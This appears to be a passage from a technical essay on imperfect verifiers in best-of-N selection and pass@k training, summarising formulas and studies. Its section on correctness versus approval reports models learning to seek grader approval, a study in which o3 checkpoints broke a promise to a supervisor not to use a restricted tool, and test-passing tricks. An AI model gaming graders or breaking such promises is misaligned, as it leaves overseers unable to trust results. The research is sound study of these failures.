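Suppose a sample is correct with probability p, and a verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f, its false-positive rate. The chance that a sample is correct and passes is then a = tp, and the chance that a sample passes at all is s = tp + f(1 − p). The system draws N samples and returns a random one of those that pass, or nothing if none do.

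At least one sample passes with probability $1-(1-s)^N$, and a sample that passes is correct with probability a/s, the formula behind Lu and colleagues' verifier gain. The chance of returning a correct answer is therefore

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and extends it to several generators. As N grows, the term in brackets approaches 1, so the whole expression approaches a/s, the verifier's precision on that prompt. More samples make the system more likely to return an answer, but they don't make a returned answer more likely to be correct.

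The table uses a verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Samples | p = 0.2, returned answer correct | p = 0.2, pass@N | p = 0.02, returned answer correct | p = 0.02, pass@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 20% | 1.9% | 2% |
| 8 | 72% | 83% | 12% | 15% |
| 64 | 83% | over 99.9% | 28% | 73% |
| No limit | 83% | 100% | 28% | 100% |

With p = 0.02 and 64 samples, the system returns an answer 99% of the time, and 72% of those answers are wrong. With the same verifier, 83% of the answers returned on the easier prompt are correct. The error rate is higher on the hard prompt because wrong samples outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 on the easier prompt.

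For a given p, the ceiling depends only on the ratio f/t. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the ceiling on the hard prompt from 28% to 79%. Accepting every correct answer instead of 95% of them would raise it to only 29%.

### What the ceiling means for pass@k training

For k = 8, the pass@k weight is 6.9 at p = 0.02 and 1.7 at p = 0.2. Pass@k training therefore puts the most weight on the prompts where accepted answers are least reliable. If this verifier also supplies the training reward, 72% of the rewarded samples are wrong at p = 0.02, compared with 17% at p = 0.2. This is an inference from the two formulas, not an experimental result.

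The harm should depend on the kind of error. If the verifier accepts each wrong sample by chance 5% of the time, the undeserved rewards are spread over many wrong answers, and a correct sample is still 19 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. But if the only wrong answer it accepts is one that makes up 4.9% of samples, and it accepts that answer every time, that answer earns a reward more than twice as often as the correct one. The crowding-out described earlier then favours the wrong answer.

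The formulas also suggest that pass@k training can stop too early when the verifier is imperfect, because single-sample accuracy still matters at large N. At p = 0.2, pass@64 is already almost 1, so the pass@64 weight is about 0.00005 and training barely improves the model on that prompt. But raising p to 0.4 would lift the verifier's ceiling from 83% to 93%.

### False positives at large N

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued against unlimited resampling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (November 2024). They used the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier and much larger test suites as the ground truth. Even with unlimited samples, several weaker models could not match the accuracy GPT-4o reached with a single sample. Those models are now old, but the argument applies to any verifier that accepts wrong answers.

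When interpreting other results, it matters whether the benchmark uses the same tests to select a program and to grade it. If it does, every false positive counts as a success. Stroebl and colleagues could see the gap only because they graded programs with different tests from the ones used to select them.

Iyengar repeated part of this analysis on 17 models and found that the false-positive rate on HumanEval rises with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. This is consistent with the earlier finding that weaker models do worse under resampling, because the share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how often the model is correct. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If 10% of a weak model's programs are correct and the tests accept 1.5% of the wrong ones, 12% of its accepted programs are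 wrong. If 90% of a strong model's programs are correct and the tests accept 31% of the wrong ones, only 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. A verifier's false-positive rate therefore depends partly on the generator and can change during training.

The share of returned answers that are wrong also grows with the number of attempts, even though each new sample is no worse than the last. Easy problems tend to pass within a few attempts, so late acceptances come mostly from hard problems. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in mathematics by asking human experts to judge solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted.

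| Attempts needed before one passed | Wrong according to experts | Wrong according to a 32B model | Wrong according to a 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

The model judges showed the same trend, but the 32B judge counted about half as many wrong solutions as the experts did, and the 72B judge about a quarter as many. Rao and colleagues are mainly concerned with lucky guesses, where the final answer matches the key but the reasoning is faulty. Such a solution may satisfy a user who wants only the answer, but it is a poor example to train on. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference pairs found with 16 samples per problem, it averaged 20.7 on five benchmarks, compared with 21.7 for pairs found with two samples.

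If wrong answers do harm, extra attempts can make a system worse even though accuracy never falls. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.02, the system uses the verifier from the table above, and a wrong answer subtracts as much value as a correct one adds. The expected value per prompt peaks at 0.19 with nine samples and falls to 0.11 with 64. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. When a wrong program subtracted four times the value a correct one added, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free.

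Iyengar's formula predicted real curves fairly well. On CodeContests, with the public tests as the verifier, its average error for sample counts up to 8,192 was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a fitted power law. With a simulated verifier, the formula's error was 1.9 points and the power law's was 7.6. The power law was more accurate for systems that return the highest-scoring candidate, where a different formula applies.

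### Why the highest score can get worse with N

Accept-or-reject selection treats all accepted answers alike, so $S_N$ never decreases as N grows. Best-of-N with a graded score instead returns the highest-scoring candidate. Its accuracy can fall as N grows, because that candidate then comes from a narrower band at the top of the score distribution.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this with a single curve. Let u be the rank of a sample's score among the model's possible samples for the prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the chance that a sample at that rank is correct. The accuracy of best-of-N is

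$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du .$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ is the density of the highest of N ranks. With 64 samples, the selected sample comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time, so the verifier's errors in that range matter a lot even if they barely affect its average accuracy.

Suppose samples in the top 1% of scores are correct 10% of the time, those in the next 9% are correct 80% of the time, and the rest are correct 15% of the time. Accuracy is 21% with a single sample, 47% with best-of-8 and 60% with best-of-24, but it falls to 47% with best-of-64 and 15% with best-of-256. If the system instead picked at random from the samples in the top 10% of scores, its accuracy would keep rising towards 73% as it drew more samples.

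The effect of increasing N in best-of-N depends on the errors in the selector's scores. If a score is the true quality plus an independent error from a normal distribution, Gui and colleagues prove that the average quality of the selected answer never declines as N grows. If very large errors are common enough, an extreme score is more likely to come from a large error than from a good answer, and accuracy falls back to that of a random sample. It can fall even lower if scores vary more for bad answers than for good ones.

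Such failures were rare in their tests of 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than average. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest at two samples and had fallen 5.9 points by 32. With three others, accuracy fell as soon as the system drew a second sample, and was down 7.6 to 17.1 points by 32.

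Performance may also start to decline only beyond the largest N tested. A selector fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until N approaches 1,000, so a curve that is still rising at 32 samples doesn't show whether performance will hold up at 1,000.

The effect of scoring errors on training also depends on whether the overrated outputs are rare or common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares training and selection in a small model that can be solved exactly. When the score overrated rare bad outputs, training first raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, and stronger optimisation then lowered it to 0.40. When the score overrated an output that was already common, both training and selection lowered the true reward from the start.

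### Errors in the training reward

Training tolerates random verifier errors better than selection does. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) used the same faulty verifier for both on GSM8K, with a one-billion-parameter model. The selection column shows the untrained model's best-of-32 accuracy, and the training columns show single-answer accuracy after 80 steps of GRPO in two runs.

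| Verifier | Best-of-32 | Training, first run | Training, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Exact | 77.2% | 44.4% | – |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| Checks only the answer's format | 21.3% | 26.0% | 22.5% |

Flipping 10% of verdicts removed 43% of the gain from selection but had no measurable effect on training. This is partly because selection relies on a few verdicts about one prompt, while training averages over thousands of verdicts. Also, when verdicts are flipped at rate ε, the expected reward is still higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, by 1 − 2ε instead of 1.

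Hou's claim that GRPO's division by the standard deviation exactly cancels this shrinkage is too strong. At p = 0.2, flipping 10% of verdicts shrinks the expected gap between right and wrong answers but slightly increases the standard deviation, so the gap falls from 2.5 standard deviations to about 1.8. The optimiser can make up for much of that because it adapts its step size to the usual size of the gradient. The comparison also measures each use of the verifier against its own gain. Selection with the noisy verifier still gave higher accuracy than either training run, though it used 32 samples per question.

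Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested more kinds of error on code. In the main experiment they trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and, with a set probability (the noise rate), reversed every test result for a group of samples. Late in training, the share of tests passed was within one point of the 89% reached without noise at noise rates up to 20%, and two points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, as the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% noise, pass@1 fell from 81% to 76%, while pass@16 matched the run without noise.

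Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise, because it flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size. At a rate of 10%, the update points in the right direction nine times out of ten. Errors on individual samples mix up the ranking within a group, and they did more damage. At the same rate, the best score was 85–86% with errors on individual samples, 89% with whole-group reversals, and 90% without noise.

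The title of Plesner and colleagues' paper is broader than their design can support. They drew the selector's errors anew each time the model was given a problem, so no wrong program passed consistently. The experiments therefore don't cover persistent errors, which a model can learn to exploit.

They also can't show whether accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. In the test of unequal error rates, one random decision determined whether all the failures in a group became passes, and another determined whether all the passes became failures. If only one of these changes happened, every sample in the group had the same reward and the model learned nothing from it. If both happened, the rewards were reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the chance of either outcome, so the test could not have found a difference.

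The errors of model judges are less random. Qwen3-8B reached 87% when a 30-billion-parameter judge predicted the test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70% and then fell to 65%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. These are single runs, and the judges differed in several ways, so the results don't establish which kind of error was responsible.

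Wrong answer keys are persistent errors, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports clear harm from them. A model trained entirely on wrong annotations matched the base model at pass@1 on MATH-500, so that measurement alone would have missed the harm. The model fell behind as k increased, and on two sets of harder competition problems it was behind at nearly every k.

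### Correctness or approval

Training with Hou's format-only verifier is a simple case of a model learning what earns approval instead of what is correct. By the end of training, 97% of responses had the required format, but few of the extra well-formed answers were right. A more capable model might base its behaviour on what it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards only good behaviour, such a model would look the same as one that does what its developers intend.

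In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model follows the grader or the user by changing its beliefs about what each prefers. They fine-tune one copy of a model on invented documents saying that graders reward one coding style and users prefer another. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader over the user. The grader gap is the difference between the copies in how often they use a given style.

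They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while similar gaps between other authorities stayed small. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives figures for a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds it needs the tool to finish the task.

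| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

This was ordinary reinforcement learning, not training on sets of samples, so it doesn't show whether pass@k training makes the tendency stronger or weaker. The arithmetic of pass@k gives some reason to worry that it makes it stronger. Suppose a genuine solution passes the tests on 60% of problems, a trick passes on the other 40%, and the model can't tell which kind it has. As in the earlier two-answer problem, the policy that maximizes pass@1 always uses the genuine solution, while the policy that maximizes pass@4 uses the trick 47% of the time.

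A generator that has learned to seek the selector's approval is also less predictable when the selector changes. Its behaviour then depends on what it predicts the new selector will reward. If there is no selector, nothing makes the generator behave as the developer intended.

### A different verifier

Replacing the verifier used in training may reduce the generator's advantage, as the results of Chow and colleagues suggest, but it can also help. Suppose training removes many of the mistakes that the original verifier catches, so the share of wrong answers it accepts rises from 5% to 20%. If p = 0.2 and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers, its ceiling drops from 83% to 54%. A second verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, both before and after training, has a ceiling of 70%, so it is worse than the original verifier before training but better afterward.

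Sometimes the mismatch is only in the scale of the scores. Iyengar compared how often wrong answers from 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter Llama models passed a fixed threshold. The larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of 19 reward models, but for only 9 of 19 after Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A test suite has no such threshold, so its developer has to add better tests.

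A verifier that works well in one subject may work poorly in another. A combined score from many verifiers selected correct answers on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same score selected correct answers on about 43% of questions, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

### A different N or temperature

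Walder and Karkhanis's results showed that a generator usually does best when the number of samples in use, N, matches the k from training. If the verifier is imperfect, how strict it should be also depends on N. Iyengar used a model to verify a coding agent's patches for real software issues. With one attempt per issue, returning every patch solved 32.5% of issues, while requiring a verifier score of at least 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some good patches and there was no second attempt. The best policy was to use no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

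Changing the sampling temperature changes the candidates. The earlier two-answer model trained for k = 4 samples answer A 53% of the time at temperature 1 and has a pass@4 of 94%. If each answer is a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises A's share to 79% and lowers pass@4 to 84%. At temperature 0, all four samples are the same, and pass@4 is 60%. Raising the temperature can also be risky, because it produces more of the unusual answers that learned verifiers overrate.

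A benchmark score at one temperature may therefore be a poor predictor of the quality of candidates at another. Before training, Hou's model scored 42% on held-out problems when it always chose the most probable token, and 21% when it sampled at temperature 1.

### A vote in place of a verifier

Replacing a verifier with a majority vote is the most serious mismatch, because pass@k training doesn't require the correct answer to be common. Suppose a generator gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and its other answers never repeat. With 16 samples, pass@16 is 97%, but the correct answer wins the vote only about 20% of the time. With 64 samples, pass@64 is almost 100%, but the correct answer wins only about 5% of the time.

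The gap between selecting with an exact verifier and selecting by vote is large even without pass@k training. With 32 samples per question, Hou's model reached 77% with an exact verifier and 46% with a vote. On MATH, Iyengar found that voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct levelled off near 43%, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample reached 98%. SPIRAL's large advantage over GRPO also disappeared under majority voting.

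A weighted vote may recover much of the loss, even with a mediocre verifier. Each sample's vote is weighted by its verifier score, and the answer with the highest total wins. In the example, a verifier that accepts 95% of correct samples and 5% of wrong ones gives the correct answer an average of 0.19 votes per sample and its main rival 0.0175, so the correct answer nearly always wins when there are many samples. The vote beats the 83% ceiling for picking one accepted sample because it combines the verifier's scores on several copies of each answer. But if the verifier accepts the rival every time, the rival gets 0.35 votes per sample and wins.

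*Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) found that weighted voting outperformed both majority voting and best-of-N on the 2024 AIME when 1.5-billion-parameter models generated eight or more samples.

### Adapting to an imperfect selector

The most direct remedy is to run a pilot that measures the whole system on a small set of labelled prompts before choosing N, the threshold and the selector. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, fits the success formulas to the pilot results and picks the settings with the highest predicted accuracy. On new tasks, it came within about 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting tested, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The pilot has to use the generator that will be deployed, because that generator's mistakes affect the false-positive rate.

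When the selector only accepts or rejects candidates, the system can also stop at the first one that passes, because later ones are no more likely to be right. On CodeContests, stopping early gave almost the same accuracy with 5–25% less computation.

Asking more judges helps only if their errors differ. The accuracy ceiling rises when repeated checks increase the ratio of correct to wrong answers accepted. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight model judges, and taking a majority vote over nine judge calls hardly changed accuracy. On GPQA, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones with the extra calls, and accuracy rose by 4.8 points with 64 samples. Developers can also train the verifier to be stricter. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), for example, penalises it 0.8 for accepting a wrong answer and 0.3 for rejecting a correct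 one.

For graded scores, limiting N is simple and fairly effective. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose a limit for each task and reward model, then tested it on the other half. In the six combinations of task and reward model where top scores were unreliable, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. A softer rule that sometimes picks lower-ranked candidates gained about as much. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes HedgeTune, a method for tuning how strongly the selector favors the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic selector that doesn't require retraining the reward model.

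Some tasks have no verifier for whole answers, but a system can check parts of an answer. In *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the system lists the claims that the candidates make about a medical image, such as which organ it shows, and notes which candidates assert or deny each one. It then uses a limited budget for the checks most likely to change which candidate it chooses. A single check can raise some candidates' scores and lower others'. In an ideal case with 64 candidates, one for every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six checks identify the right candidate, whereas checking whole candidates one by one could take 63.

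The measured gains were much smaller. On four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidates per question, the method beat majority voting by 0.26 to 0.58 points, and on two of the four sets the difference could be due to chance. Many of the checks were barely better than guessing. On the hardest set, 706 of the 1,333 questions that majority voting got wrong had no correct candidate, so no selector could have chosen a correct answer. The paper suggests training generators to produce more varied candidates whose claims are easier to check, but it doesn't test this.
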